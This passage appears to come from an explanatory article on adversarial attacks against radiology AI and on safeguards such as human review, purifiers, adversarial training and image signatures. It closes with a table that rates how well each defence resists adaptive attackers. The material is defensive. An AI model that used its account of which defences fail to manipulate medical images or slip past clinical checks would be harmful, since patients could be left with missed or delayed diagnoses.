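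Automation can therefore remove the safeguard without any change to the model. An attack on software that only reorders a radiologist's worklist might delay a patient's diagnosis, but if the same software cleared scans without a radiologist, the attack could prevent the diagnosis altogether. Joel and colleagues warn that relying on AI without human intervention could be "dangerous and irresponsible". Abtahi and colleagues write that models already interpret X-rays and CT scans with minimal oversight, although the NHS still describes its tools as a second pair of eyes.

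A radiologist who finds a cancer that an attack hid from the model protects the patient, but may mistake the model's miss for an ordinary error. Whenever the radiologist and the model disagree, the hospital could keep the exact image the model received and compare it with the stored original.

Human review requires no new clinical evidence if the manufacturer's study already tested the software with clinicians who work in the same way. A manufacturer that later wants its software to clear scans without a radiologist is changing the intended use and needs evidence for the new use. It also has to reconsider its security, because it can no longer count on a radiologist to notice what the model missed.

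The table compares these measures with the filters discussed earlier. The last column covers the case where the maker adds the defence to a product it has already validated.

| Defence | Alters the image the model reads? | Changes the model? | Resists adaptive attackers? | Needs new clinical evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing or compression | Yes | No | Poorly | Yes |
| Diffusion purifier | Yes, and may invent detail | No | Partly, but much less than early tests suggested | Yes |
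| Randomised smoothing | Yes, by adding noise | No | Yes, but only for very small changes | Yes |
| Adversarial training | No | Yes | Partly, mainly for attacks like those used in training | Yes |
| Detector with referral to a person | No | No | Poorly in the tests so far | Some, on false alarms and patients left without a result |
| Digital signature | No | No | Yes, for changes made after signing | Usually little, if few images fail the check |
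| Network security | No | No | Partly, by limiting access to images | Usually none |
| Independent reading by a clinician | No | No | Often for noise and hidden text, poorly for false tumours | None if the original study covered it |
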